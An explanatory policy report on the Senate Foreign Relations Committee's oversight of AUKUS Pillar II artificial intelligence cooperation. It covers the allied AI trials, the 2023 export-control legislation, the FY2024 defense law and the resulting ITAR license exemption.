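# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and AUKUS Pillar II cooperation on artificial intelligence

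## What AUKUS does with artificial intelligence, and why a Senate committee has a say

AUKUS is a security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States launched in September 2021. Its first part, Pillar I, is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second, Pillar II, is joint work on advanced military technology, including artificial intelligence. American law restricts the export of military technology, even to close allies and even as computer files. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee oversees that law in the Senate, which gives it a say in Pillar II.

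Pillar II runs largely through working groups. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro, 2024), a Congressional Research Service survey, counts at least eight. Six deal with technologies: undersea capabilities, quantum technologies, AI and autonomy, advanced cyber, hypersonic and counter-hypersonic weapons, and electronic warfare. The other two, innovation and information sharing, support those six. In 2022 the White House said the AI group aimed to make decision-making faster and more precise and to defend against threats that use AI.

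Some AI work happens outside the AI group, though. One of the most concrete AI projects, a set of algorithms for finding submarines, belongs to the undersea group. "Autonomy" is also a broader term than "AI", since an underwater drone that follows a pre-set route is autonomous to a degree without any machine learning on board.

### Why sharing a model can require a license

The Arms Export Control Act gives the president control over exports of military goods, services and technical data. The State Department applies the act through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which define "export" broadly and include the US Munitions List, a catalog of controlled items.

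If a US company trains a model to pick out submarines in recordings from a military sonar on the Munitions List, the ITAR treats the model as technical data because it is software directly related to a listed item. Technical data is itself a defense article, so emailing the model to a partner in Adelaide is an arms export, as is explaining its inner workings to an Australian engineer in Virginia. If the company's staff help the Australians retrain the model or fit it to an aircraft, they are providing a defense service, which also needs approval. Passing the model on from Australia to Britain would be a retransfer, which involves the State Department again. A project in which three countries keep improving one another's models can require these steps repeatedly.

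Few entries on the Munitions List cover an item because it uses AI. The list usually covers items for their military function, though some entries come close to naming AI, such as the one for control systems that let drones fly as a swarm.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2024), the ITAR require no license for transfers under an international armaments cooperation agreement, which lets the Pentagon run joint research with a foreign government. When the three governments announced their AI trials, they did not say which legal route the American contributions took.

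The ITAR cover military items. The Commerce Department runs separate regulations for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and for some military items that were removed from the Munitions List in reforms under President Obama. Commerce would usually control a commercial processor inside a drone, while State would control the targeting software running on it. One AI system can therefore involve two departments and two Senate committees, since the Banking Committee handles Commerce's export controls.

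American arms reach foreign buyers by two routes. In Foreign Military Sales, the US government sells to another government, and the ITAR do not apply. In Direct Commercial Sales, a registered US company sells directly to the foreign buyer under a State Department license. State Department official Jessica Lewis testified in May 2023 that the "vast majority" of US-Australian defense trade went through the government route. That route suits a finished aircraft better than an unfinished AI model that engineers at several companies want to pass back and forth. Nicastro writes that export controls may affect Pillar II more comprehensively than the submarine program because Pillar II's aims and participants are more scattered.

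### The committee's powers

The committee's main power is over the Arms Export Control Act, because bills to amend it normally go to the committee. It also reviews individual sales. Above certain values, the president must notify Congress before a sale by either route can proceed. Congress can stop the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval in time, though the president can veto the resolution. In practice, an older custom gives the committee more leverage. The State Department informally shows the committee's leaders large sales before the formal notice, and a single objection at that stage can hold a sale up.

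The committee also has a role in licensing exemptions, which bears directly on AUKUS. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must send a certification to the committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee at least 30 days before exempting a country from licensing under the act's general exemption provision. Both committees must also receive a finding by the Attorney General that the agreement with that country requires records good enough to prosecute violations.

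The Senate's rules give the Armed Services Committee, rather than Foreign Relations, jurisdiction over the Department of Defense and military research and development, so it authorizes the programs that build drones and pay for joint experiments. It can authorize funding for a shared algorithm without settling whether an American company may send that algorithm to Australia.

The Armed Services Committee also writes the Senate's version of the annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Few foreign policy bills get their own floor time, so the Foreign Relations Committee often negotiates to have its text included in the defense act, as it did with the AUKUS provisions in the act for fiscal year 2024.

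### From Upavon to Shoalwater Bay

The first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire, England. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) organized it. The US Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* describes AI-enabled equipment from all three countries working as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time.

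A model trained to recognize one kind of tank may miss a vehicle absent from its training data. Engineers would ordinarily retrain it in a laboratory with new examples, then reload it. At Upavon the teams retrained models while the drones were flying, "at the edge", as the Australian Department of Defence (2023) put it, meaning near the operation instead of in a distant data center. They also swapped models and ran them on one another's drones. Hugh Jeffrey, the Australian official who attended, said the partners received each update immediately.

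The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* lists two types of drone, the British Blue Bear Ghost and the CT220, which Boeing and its subsidiary Insitu supplied from Australia. The ground vehicles were a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armored vehicle, a Viking robotic vehicle, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, a troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. More than 70 people took part. The ministry named no American drone, and the New Zealand Ministry of Defence, in a document it released under its information law, noted that the British list of industry participants included two British and two Australian companies. It is therefore unclear what the United States contributed to the swarm. The governments published no accuracy figures and did not say how long retraining took, so outsiders can tell that the exchange of models worked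 but not how well the models performed.

By the end of 2023, the AUKUS work on artificial intelligence was called Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023) lists its uses as force protection, precision targeting, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The ministers aimed to bring the technologies into national programs in 2024.

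A second trial, in South Australia in October 2023, tested whether robotic vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected while under attack. British and American ground vehicles stood in for missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles, and Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with positioning signals. The vehicles carried no weapons, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* (2024) mentions "a large number of missions", including route reconnaissance, but understandably doesn't give the number that failed, since a list of successful attacks would be useful to an adversary.

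The partners then took the technology to Project Convergence, a US-led exercise, where several drones from each country shared the same airspace. A joint team on the ground retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". The Australian Department of Defence (2024) specifies that the strikes were simulated. It also quotes Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official, who said the United States benefited because the partners were no longer training their systems "based solely on US operational data". The shared data also complicates the application of export law, because a model trained on it may be subject to restrictions from all three countries.

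In August 2024, eight months after the ministers set their 2024 goal, the UK government still described putting the technology onto national platforms as a future step, to be taken "once proven".

The largest test on public record took place in July 2025 at Talisman Sabre, a multinational exercise in Australia. The Australian Department of Defence says the partners put their AI on air, land and sea vehicles to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland. A military headquarters directed the work, and the strikes were again simulated. The department did not name the vehicles or report the results. In March 2026 the partners returned to Salisbury Plain for a British Army experiment with drones and a shared command hub. The hub passed mission and sensor data among the three forces in near real time.

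### Listening for submarines

The undersea group uses AI for a narrower purpose, to sort through sonobuoy data and classify the sounds. Sonobuoys are floating sensors, dropped by the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft, that listen for submarines and radio back what they pick up. All three countries fly the P-8A, so it is well suited to shared software.

In December 2023 the ministers said the partners had demonstrated common algorithms for sonobuoy data from each nation and "will deploy" them on several systems, including the P-8A. Dstl (2023) reported two weeks later that British algorithms had processed data on US patrol aircraft for the first time. In March 2025 the teams ran new versions of the algorithms against each other at Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. The software first flew on an Australian P-8A that July, during the Talisman Sabre exercise.

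The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) gives the fullest account of that flight. The system combined data feeds and offered the crew suggestions in real time, while the operators kept control. "AI is a helper, not a decider," said Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the air force's lead on responsible AI for the project. Captain Adam Allica, the project's Australian military lead, said the models let crews find and identify adversaries faster than human operators could alone. The department gave no figures to support this most important claim, such as a detection rate or a count of false alarms. It also did not say whether the aircraft were tracking a real submarine, or whether the software stayed on board after the exercise.

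### Maritime Big Play

Maritime Big Play is the partners' series of exercises with uncrewed systems at sea. Most of what the governments have described is communication and remote control, though the series often appears in lists of AUKUS work on AI. In October 2024, operators at Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, controlled vehicles off the US coast, and Americans controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay.

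The best-known test followed in July 2025 and involved Excalibur, a 12-meter British uncrewed submarine. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that a center in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from the vessel's home port of Plymouth, had controlled it in British waters. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) made a more modest claim, that Australia had shown it could transfer control of the vessel from Jervis Bay back to the UK. Both accounts can be true if Australia held control for a while and then returned it. Neither organization said how long Australia had control or what the vessel did during that time. In the same exercise, the partners and Japan sent tasks to an underwater vehicle by sound, which means it doesn't have to surface to receive orders.

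Late in 2025, more than 200 military staff, scientists and industry participants tested about 30 systems off eastern Australia. The systems included the OWL-B, a flying munition that destroys itself when it attacks, and Speartooth, a large underwater drone used to test the partners' payloads. The plans for 2026 are more closely related to AI. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) lists common command-and-control software, a shared baseline for autonomy and a simulated environment for testing, which would make it easier to move a model from one navy's drone to another's. The most recent demonstration used crewed and autonomous systems off Southern California in October 2026, according to Singsit's *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026).

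### The first signature project

Pillar II has a long record of trials but a thin public record of equipment in service. David Nockels, who leads Pillar II for Australia, rejected the charge that it had delivered nothing, saying in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* of June 2026 that the difficulty was that much of the work is classified. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and every example Nockels could give in public was a test, an exercise or a demonstration. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, Bryce Barros points out that a successful experiment does not by itself put anything in military users' hands. Barros would judge Pillar II by how well it meets agreed military needs and how long it takes to get from agreeing on a need to first fielding.

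On May 30, 2026, in Singapore, the three defense ministers announced the first Pillar II "signature project", which will develop payloads and enabling systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery starting in 2027. Payloads are what the vehicles carry, such as sensors or weapons. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) lists missions that include guarding seabed infrastructure, surveillance, strike and mine countermeasures. The British minister, John Healey, pledged more than £150 million, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026).

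Each country will first develop payloads for a different military effect through its own programs and offer them to the other two, with joint development to follow. When Nockels spoke in June, the partners had not settled the final list of payloads, and Australia planned to draw on those already under consideration for its own forces. The 2027 deliveries may therefore come more from existing national projects than from joint development.

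AI has no stated role in the project. None of the three ministers mentioned it in Singapore, and the published mission list omits it. The "enabling systems" could still include AI, since a vehicle out of radio contact must steer itself and interpret its sensor data to some extent. Three Australian companies also hold contracts for undersea communication and control of autonomous systems, which Nockels linked to the project. But the governments have not said that the sonobuoy algorithms, or the models from the land and air trials, will be installed on the vehicles.

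In the most visible step since then, Excalibur launched an inert Mk 48 torpedo on September 13, 2026, at a test range in Scotland, during a joint test by the British and US navies. In the newsletter article *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, Rafidiarimanda (2026) treats the launch as progress on the signature project and says it was meant to prove the interface between the torpedo and the vehicle.

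## How the committee wrote its AUKUS bill in 2023

By early 2023 the committee's two leaders agreed that American export law might have to change for AUKUS to work. In March, Export Compliance Daily (2023), a trade publication, reported that Bob Menendez, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the committee, would work on any legislation the partnership needed. Jim Risch of Idaho, the senior Republican, wanted the Biden administration to adapt its export controls, especially for Pillar II technologies such as AI. That month the two asked the State Department to appoint an AUKUS coordinator, according to a briefing by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. Menendez and Risch disagreed about what Australia and Britain should have to do before the United States loosened its rules.

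### The TORPEDO Act

On May 4, 2023, Risch and Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the *Truncating Onerous Regulations for Partners and Enhancing Deterrence Operations (TORPEDO) Act* (2023) in the U.S. Senate, which referred it to the committee. The bill mainly sought to treat Australia and Britain like Canada, which the president can exempt from licensing without first concluding a binding agreement with it on export controls. The Arms Export Control Act normally requires such an agreement before an exemption. The State Department would still have had to write the exemption for Australia and Britain into its regulations.

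Treaties with Australia and Britain already exempted some commercial transfers among approved companies and agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2023) warned that the treaties might not cover all the technology cooperation planned under AUKUS.

Risch and Hagerty also wanted an "open general license", a standing permission that exporters can use without applying for each transfer. It would have covered unclassified items moving among the governments and approved companies of the United States, Australia, Britain and Canada, but not missile technology. Exporters would have kept a record of each transfer. The TORPEDO Act would have required hardware to be for the use of one of the four governments, but it exempted technical data from that requirement. Since a military AI model can count as technical data, two approved companies could have exchanged one under this license without a government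 customer for it.

The bill mentioned AI several times, mostly in definitions, findings and a required report on the working groups. The only operative mention was in a policy for releasing technology, which would have required the State Department to review key capabilities, including AI, in advance on a "fast track" with a presumption of approval. But that policy applied only to Foreign Military Sales, the route less suited to unfinished AI models. The open general license would probably have helped joint AI work more, though it didn't mention AI.

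A separate provision would have created a license exception for dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department controls. The exception would have been open to almost any citizen or company of the three partner countries that was not on a US restricted list.

### The July compromise

On July 13 the committee approved an AUKUS amendment to the State Department Authorization Act, which Menendez and Risch had introduced together. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Menendez, Kaine Praise Bipartisan Committee Approval of Amendment* (2023) lists six measures. Three would support the submarine program by authorizing the transfer of two Virginia-class submarines and the sale of a third, letting the president accept Australian money for submarine work, and allowing American firms to train Australian private-sector workers. The fourth would provide for a senior adviser for AUKUS at the State Department.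 The fifth would give Australia and Britain priority in Foreign Military Sales, with advance clearance for AUKUS technologies, and the sixth would make it easier to exempt both countries from commercial export licensing.

Under the committee's text (2023), that exemption could not take effect for a country until 30 days after the Secretary of State certified to Congress that the country's export controls were comparable to American ones. Risch's TORPEDO Act had no such condition, and its findings declared the two countries' controls "sufficiently comparable" already. The committee left that judgment to the State Department, which would have to make it separately for each country and provide a detailed assessment that the public could read.

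Even after certification, the exemption would cover only people and organizations approved by both the State Department and a ministry in the partner country. It would also not apply to anything on an existing statutory list of exclusions. Risch's bill would have deleted that list.

In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on AUKUS Legislation* (2023), Risch called the result a compromise and praised it for removing barriers to Pillar II. But on the same day he filed a revised version of his own TORPEDO text as an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill, with ten Republican co-sponsors (Congressional Record, 2023). The amendment kept the exemption without certification and added tight deadlines for license decisions.

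| | TORPEDO Act (May 4) | Risch's defense bill amendment (July 13) | Committee compromise (July 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for the exemption | No bilateral agreement needed, as for Canada | Same | Certification that the partner's export controls are comparable |
| Release policy naming AI | Government sales only, with a presumption of approval | Government and commercial sales, with a presumption of approval | Government and commercial sales, expedited but with no presumption |
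| Deadline for license decisions | None | 14 days under a government AUKUS agreement, otherwise 30 days for review | 30 days under a government AUKUS agreement, otherwise 45 days, where practicable |
| Open general license | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exception for Commerce Department items | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expiry of the exemption | None | None | After 15 years, renewable for five |

For AI, the compromise improved on the May bill in one respect, by extending the release policy to Direct Commercial Sales, the route that companies use, and applying it to technology that the exemption did not reach. An AI model too sensitive for license-free trade could therefore still get a faster review. The committee also wanted a list of technologies cleared in advance, but the list could not include items that lacked an exemption under the ITAR, which were the items most in need of advance clearance. The State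 Department would also have to report every two years on several areas of work, including AI and autonomy.

The Senate passed its defense bill that month with the export provisions included. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chairman Menendez Applauds Senate Passage of National Defense Legislation*, Menendez said the AUKUS measures would streamline exports of military technology "while guarding against espionage". The committee formally reported its own bill only afterward, on August 22, according to the Senate's record of the *Department of State Authorization Act of 2023* (2023).

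Risch and the administration both claimed the text as their own. In the Defense News article *AUKUS Succeeds If US Eases Defense Regulations for Allies*, Risch wrote that the committee had passed the "core regulatory changes" of the TORPEDO Act. Jessica Lewis, the State Department official in charge of arms transfers, told the committee that the Senate had adopted the substance of the administration's proposal. Both claims had some basis, since the list of AI and other technologies in the release policy is almost word for word Risch's, but the certification requirement gave the administration a safeguard that Risch had wanted to omit.

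### The September hearing

The committee held a hearing on AUKUS on September 6, before the House and Senate had agreed on a final defense bill. Nextgov's *AUKUS partnership success hinges on export controls for sensitive tech, officials say* (2023) reported that the witnesses stressed AI, quantum science and hypersonic technology.

Mara Karlin, a senior Pentagon policy official, used the April drone trial as the main evidence of progress. In *Statement by Dr. Mara E. Karlin* (2023), the AI working group is the only one with a completed demonstration. She told the senators that the groups on cyber, electronic warfare, quantum science and undersea warfare were making "steady progress", but gave no examples.

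Karlin asked Congress for legislation that would authorize the sale of Virginia-class submarines, permit the government to accept Australian money for American submarine production, allow it to arrange training with Australian companies, and create exemptions from export licensing. Only the last request directly concerned Pillar II.

Lewis explained the exemption in her written testimony, *AUKUS* (2023). Approved recipients in the three countries could transfer most defense items, including classified ones, to one another without a State Department license. An approved British company could pass an American item to an approved Australian one without further permission, but sending it to a fourth country would still require permission. License-free retransfer may matter as much as license-free export for jointly revised AI models.

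Because the legislation was unfinished, Lewis also described a stopgap, the AUKUS Trade Authorization Mechanism, which would use powers the State Department already had. The three governments would list the programs that counted as AUKUS work, then agree on lists of ineligible technologies and of organizations that could receive the rest. An exporter would check a transfer against all three lists and, if it passed, could go ahead without case-by-case review. The exporter would have to keep records in case investigators later suspected that the technology had been diverted. The mechanism would cover commercial sales and some items that had previously gone through the government route.

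Tying permission to a program suits a joint experiment better than the move into service that usually follows. Lewis said that a transfer to a non-AUKUS program would need standard authorization. Under the stopgap, if the partners trained a submarine detector in an approved AUKUS project and Australia then wanted to put it in a purely national system, the software could become harder to transfer just as it was entering service. The committee's exemption was not limited to AUKUS programs.

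Hagerty supported the AI side of AUKUS, with a bill of his own that would have loosened export controls, but he doubted the submarine side. According to Radio Free Asia's *US senators question defense sharing with Australia* (2023), he objected that the US Navy was 25 percent short of its goal of 66 attack submarines and that American yards were building only about 1.2 a year. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, replied that Australian investment would help the yards build faster, but that Australia would pay only if it could count on getting submarines. Lewis thanked the committee for getting the export text through the Senate and described the ship transfer legislation as still before Congress.

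### Whether allies can be trusted with technology

Risch argued at the hearing that if the other Five Eyes governments could protect intelligence, they could protect military technology. The United States shares highly sensitive material with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand through this intelligence partnership. Risch had served on both the Foreign Relations and Intelligence Committees for 15 years, and had noticed early on that the US government treated the same allies very differently in the two fields. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Risch Opening Statement at Hearing on AUKUS*, he called the administration's demands for extensive legal reform in Australia and Britain "frankly condescending".

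Risch's own bill weakens that charge. The TORPEDO Act declared the partners' controls comparable, but it also included a finding that AUKUS "requires regulatory and licensing changes" from all three countries. Risch had also backed the July compromise, which included a certification requirement. He seems to have disagreed with the administration mostly about how much reform to demand and whether the exemption should wait for it.

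Menendez answered that the comparison was poor. "We share intelligence with government officials," he said, whereas an export exemption lets technology reach private parties and so calls for closer oversight. He cited a recent warning by Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security agency, about the extent of Chinese espionage there. Still, Menendez had sponsored an exemption himself, and he told the hearing that the concerns were "legitimate on both sides". Risch accepted that Menendez's fear of AUKUS becoming a "trojan horse" for unwanted changes deserved attention, but thought it might be overdone.

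The distinction between officials and companies weakens Risch's argument but does not defeat it, because the committee's text would have limited the exemption to recipients that two governments had approved. The espionage warning is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it showed that spies were trying to get Australian secrets but not that they had obtained American technology from an Australian company. Neither side cited such a case in the exchanges that Radio Free Asia reported.

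Lewis told the senators that a country seeking a particular American technology should not be able to get it by going somewhere with looser export controls. If American law forbade a company to share a design with a foreign customer but Australian law did not, license-free trade would let that customer get the design through Australia. The certification requirement addresses this concern directly, because comparable laws would close the gap. It does much less to address Menendez's concern, because a spy who breaks into a company's network is already breaking the law.

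House members had argued more bitterly over the same question in July. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had introduced two bills to exempt Australia and Britain. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said a blanket exemption would allow "unfettered transfers of our most sensitive defense technology", including to private firms exposed to Chinese theft. He thought the two countries should ask the State Department for exemptions under existing law, according to Radio Free Asia's *Democrats question proposed part of AUKUS deal* (2023).

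Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired that committee, replied that the department would never grant one, because it "does not want to give up its bureaucratic power over licensing". His objection also applied to the Senate's compromise, which said only that the Secretary of State "may" exempt the partners and let the same department decide whether their laws were good enough. The two parties agreed on submarines in the House committee, but submarines drew sharper doubts in the Senate, where the export text had already passed.

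McCaul also said that the United States had never denied Australia a sale or license. If that is true, the value of the reviews may be questioned, though a review can also be useful if it leads to conditions on an approval or discourages a doubtful application. Risch's bill would have required figures on applications that the department denied, returned or approved with conditions, which would have helped to show what the reviews achieved.

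Charles Edel, an Australia specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Radio Free Asia that the existing process could exempt key technologies, but perhaps not fast enough, or with enough certainty, for businesses to invest on a large scale.

### What changes when the export is a model

In their written testimony, Lewis mentioned AI only in a list of technologies, and Karlin described the April trial but did not connect AI to the dispute over trust. Risch did not discuss AI in his opening statement. Applying the argument to AI therefore requires inference.

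Menendez's concern is more serious for AI because a trained model can be copied. Its behavior depends largely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these fit in a file. Someone who steals a missile design still has to build the missile, but someone who steals a model's weights can run it on suitable computers. The owner may never notice the theft, because the original is still there. An adversary could also test camouflage and decoys against a stolen target-recognition model until something worked.

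But a license offers only limited protection against that kind of theft, because it governs who may receive the file and on what terms. After the file arrives, its safety depends mainly on the recipient's computer security and staff, much as it would under an exemption. Certification that Australia's export laws match America's is little evidence that a small Australian software company can keep intruders out of its servers. For AI, the choice of approved recipients and the security required of them may matter more than the comparison of laws that the committee focused on.

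The need for speed supports Risch's position. If each new version of a model needed its own license, even the 14-day deadline in his amendment would be far too slow for retraining in flight, as in the April trial. One license can cover a continuing exchange, so the partners won't always need a new one, but they might still have to go back to the State Department after an unplanned change of recipient or purpose. Frequent retraining also limits the damage from some thefts, since an old copy loses value as the partners improve the model. A stolen copy can still be dangerous because later versions may have the same blind spots.

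## What the 2023 law says about AI, and how the license exemption works

The House and Senate settled their differences in the FY2024 NDAA, which became law on December 22, 2023. US Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XIII, Subtitle B* (2023) keeps the committee's main condition, that no country gets an exemption without certification, but removes much of the executive branch's discretion. The committee's July text let the Secretary of State choose whether to exempt a certified country after 30 days, while under the final law the president "shall immediately" exempt it.

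Congress named AI in three places, none of them in the section that creates the exemption.

### Where the law names AI

Section 1321 lists AI alongside hypersonic, quantum and undersea technologies in Pillar II. This is only a definition and does not require anyone to act.

Section 1333 requires the State Department to report on AUKUS within a year and every two years after that, so the second report is due in December 2026. The report covers the whole partnership, but most of the specific questions Congress asked concern submarines, including what Pillar I costs, how the workforce is developing, and when the bases in Western Australia will be ready. "Artificial intelligence and autonomy" is one of eight lines of effort under Pillar II, and for each of them Congress asked only for an assessment of how the three countries are trying to work together more closely. It did not ask how well the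 shared models perform or whether any have entered service, so a few general sentences on AI might satisfy the requirement.

Section 1341 has more force because it is the one binding instruction that names AI. It keeps the committee's "anticipatory release policy", under which officials must consider in advance what technology, including AI, they are willing to release to Australia, Britain and Canada. The policy applies only to items that no ITAR exemption covers, so it covers only AI that still needs case-by-case approval. Congress asked for quick decisions on such items but set no deadline for writing the policy.

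Several neighboring provisions affect AI without naming it. Section 1331 creates a senior adviser for AUKUS at the State Department, who reports directly to the secretary and may not hold any other post. The section also required a report, within 120 days, on how long license reviews for Australia and Britain took and how many applications the department had denied or approved with conditions. The report also had to count certain violations that Australian and British parties had disclosed, including poor cybersecurity and unauthorized access to technical data. Congress did not require the department to publish these figures, though Risch and Menendez could have used such figures in 2023, when they argued over whether allies could be trusted with American technology.

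Under section 1332, the Pentagon must brief the committee twice a year through 2029. The Pentagon also had to make a plan to reduce its use of the NOFORN marking, which bars release to foreign nationals. This reduction could matter to AI teams as much as export licensing does, because partners cannot train a model together on data that one of them is not allowed to see.

Section 1342 keeps the committee's list of equipment cleared in advance, which is limited to uncrewed aircraft, hypersonic systems and items under an ITAR exemption. A drone with AI on board could therefore qualify without an exemption, but a stand-alone AI model for sonar would need one.

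### From certification to exemption

Section 1343 added the AUKUS exemption to the Arms Export Control Act. It gave the president 120 days, until April 20, 2024, to decide whether Australia and the United Kingdom each met two conditions. Each country had to have export controls comparable to American ones for US-origin military items and offer the United States a comparable exemption from its own controls.

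If a country fell short, the president had to tell the Senate committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee which conditions the country had missed and what it should do to meet them. The president then had to reassess the country at least every 120 days. This schedule partly addressed McCaul's complaint that the State Department would never give up its licensing power, because the department still judged the partners' laws but had to keep explaining a refusal.

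The limits in the committee's July text still apply after certification. Both governments must approve the recipients, and the exemption does not cover items on the older statutory list, which includes missile technology. It also does not cover items that the countries exclude.

The president may suspend the exemption if a country drops its own exemption for American goods. The president may also do so if the country's controls are no longer comparable and a substantial change in circumstances makes suspension necessary to protect vital American interests. Otherwise the exemption lasts until December 2038, and the Secretary of State may renew it for five years by certifying that it serves the vital national interest.

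The two foreign affairs committees receive an annual report on how the exemption is working. They also receive quarterly reports on certain large transfers that would otherwise have needed advance notice to Congress.

Exporters and the State Department disagreed about how much advance notice Congress had meant to give up. Four commenters on the draft rules argued that a transfer that needs no license should need no notification either. The department replied that Congress had waived one set of notification rules but kept another for large commercial sales. According to the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), a transfer above the notification thresholds cannot use the exemption. The committee can therefore still review the largest commercial deals and informally hold them up.

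### The wait for certification

The first deadline passed without a certification. Harris (2024), in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*, reported in April that the State Department had updated Congress on its efforts but had not certified either country. Risch, who had wanted an exemption that required no certification, protested. On May 1, the department published draft rules so that it could act quickly once the partners qualified.

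By August, Australia and Britain had created matching exemptions for the United States and, in the department's words, "made changes and commitments regarding their own laws and processes". Australia's changes included the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, which loosened controls on trade with the United States and Britain but tightened them for other countries. One commenter supported the law but feared it would mean more compliance work for Australian companies.

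The department certified both countries in August, and the exemption took effect on September 1, 2024, as ITAR section 126.7. The Australian and British governments expected the changes to lift restrictions on billions of dollars of exports a year and eliminate hundreds of licenses, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024). A month later, two senior House Republicans who wanted the rules eased further warned that American limits on arms exports could hinder competition with China, according to Robertson's *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK* (2024).

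### What the Excluded Technology List means for AI

The Excluded Technology List, which the State Department published with the exemption, does not name artificial intelligence in any entry. Its entries refer to parts of the Munitions List, so when the list covers an AI model, it is usually because of the equipment the model serves.

Two changes between the May draft and the August rule helped AI projects. The draft would have excluded certain source code from the exemption. Five commenters objected, and some pointed out that engineers need source code to develop and integrate systems together. The department deleted that exclusion. A model's weights are not source code, but a partner who wants to retrain the model will usually also want the training code.

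The department also narrowed the exclusion for missile technology, so that it no longer covers the drone flight control and vehicle management systems in the Munitions List entry on swarming. The department reasoned that these systems were plainly for drones and not for rockets. Many other items labeled as missile technology remained excluded.

Undersea AI faces tighter limits. The list excludes two kinds of underwater acoustic equipment, classified or not, and directly related technical data. Many commenters asked the department to narrow or clarify this entry, which the draft called "naval acoustic spectrum control and awareness", and two suggested limiting it to classified items. After consulting the Pentagon, the department refused to narrow it. The algorithms that sort sonobuoy data on the P-8A may well fall under this entry, though the governments have not said how they categorize them.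 If so, the partnership's main trade exemption does not cover that project.

The department dropped an exclusion covering manufacturing know-how for classified uncrewed vessels. But it kept the exclusion of manufacturing know-how for items used only in classified payloads or in classified methods of making underwater drones harder to detect. For those items, it also added an exclusion of design methods and engineering analysis. These exclusions could affect the payloads that the partners are now developing as their first signature project.

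A separate change to the Munitions List addresses autonomy more directly. Since September 2025, one entry has covered untethered, uncrewed vessels of more than 3,000 pounds that can operate "without human interaction" for over 24 hours or 70 nautical miles, according to a US State Department fact sheet (2025). The department added a separate license exemption for uncrewed underwater vessels at the same time.

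Classified intelligence equipment and classified technical data directly related to it are also on the Excluded Technology List. Some exporters may have thought that certain software for analyzing intelligence was no longer on the Munitions List. In August 2026 the US State Department (2026) stated in a notice that such software "has been and remains controlled". The catch-all category at the end of the Munitions List could also cover new kinds of military AI. Anything the department puts in that category needs a license unless the department's written decision grants access to the exemption.

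Most of the criticism was about the list's length. Several commenters asked the department to shorten it to help Pillar II, and two complained that parts of it were stricter than the long-standing exemption for Canada. Another argued that if the partners' export controls were comparable, the United States had no reason to exclude more items than the law required. The department replied that some exclusions came from statute and others from national security policy, but it declined to publish its reason for each, which makes the policy choices hard for companies to challenge. Two commenters, however, opposed the whole exemption because they thought it could lead to unsecured trade in weapons.

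The department promised to review the list every year for five years. Industry groups were still asking for cuts to it in 2025, when the researcher Tom Corben complained that export controls could determine whether an Australian technician "is even allowed to look at that technology", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS nations should exempt more tech from trade controls, researcher says* (2025). The final rule, published that December, left the list unchanged, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted.

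### Sending a target-recognition model to Adelaide

Suppose an American company has trained a model to recognize armored vehicles in infrared video from a small drone. The model is part of a targeting system on the Munitions List. The company wants to send the weights, training code and documentation to a software firm in Adelaide, which will retrain the model on Australian footage.

Because the model is directly related to a listed system, the company treats it as technical data, which the exemption covers. A general image-recognition model with no such link would probably fall under the Commerce Department's rules instead. The company checks the conditions in section 126.7 itself, without asking the State Department to approve the transfer, and bears the risk of getting them wrong.

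The files must stay within the three countries. The Australian firm can use a server in Adelaide, but if it rents processors in Singapore and decrypts the files there to retrain the model, the transfer falls outside the exemption.

Both companies must also be eligible. The American one must be registered with the State Department and in good standing. The Australian one must be on the department's list of authorized users, which means both governments have vetted it. Anyone else with access to the files must also qualify, so the exemption might not apply if an unqualified subcontractor hired to label the footage can open the model or its documentation. Since December 2025, Australian federal departments and British national ones have qualified without being on the list.

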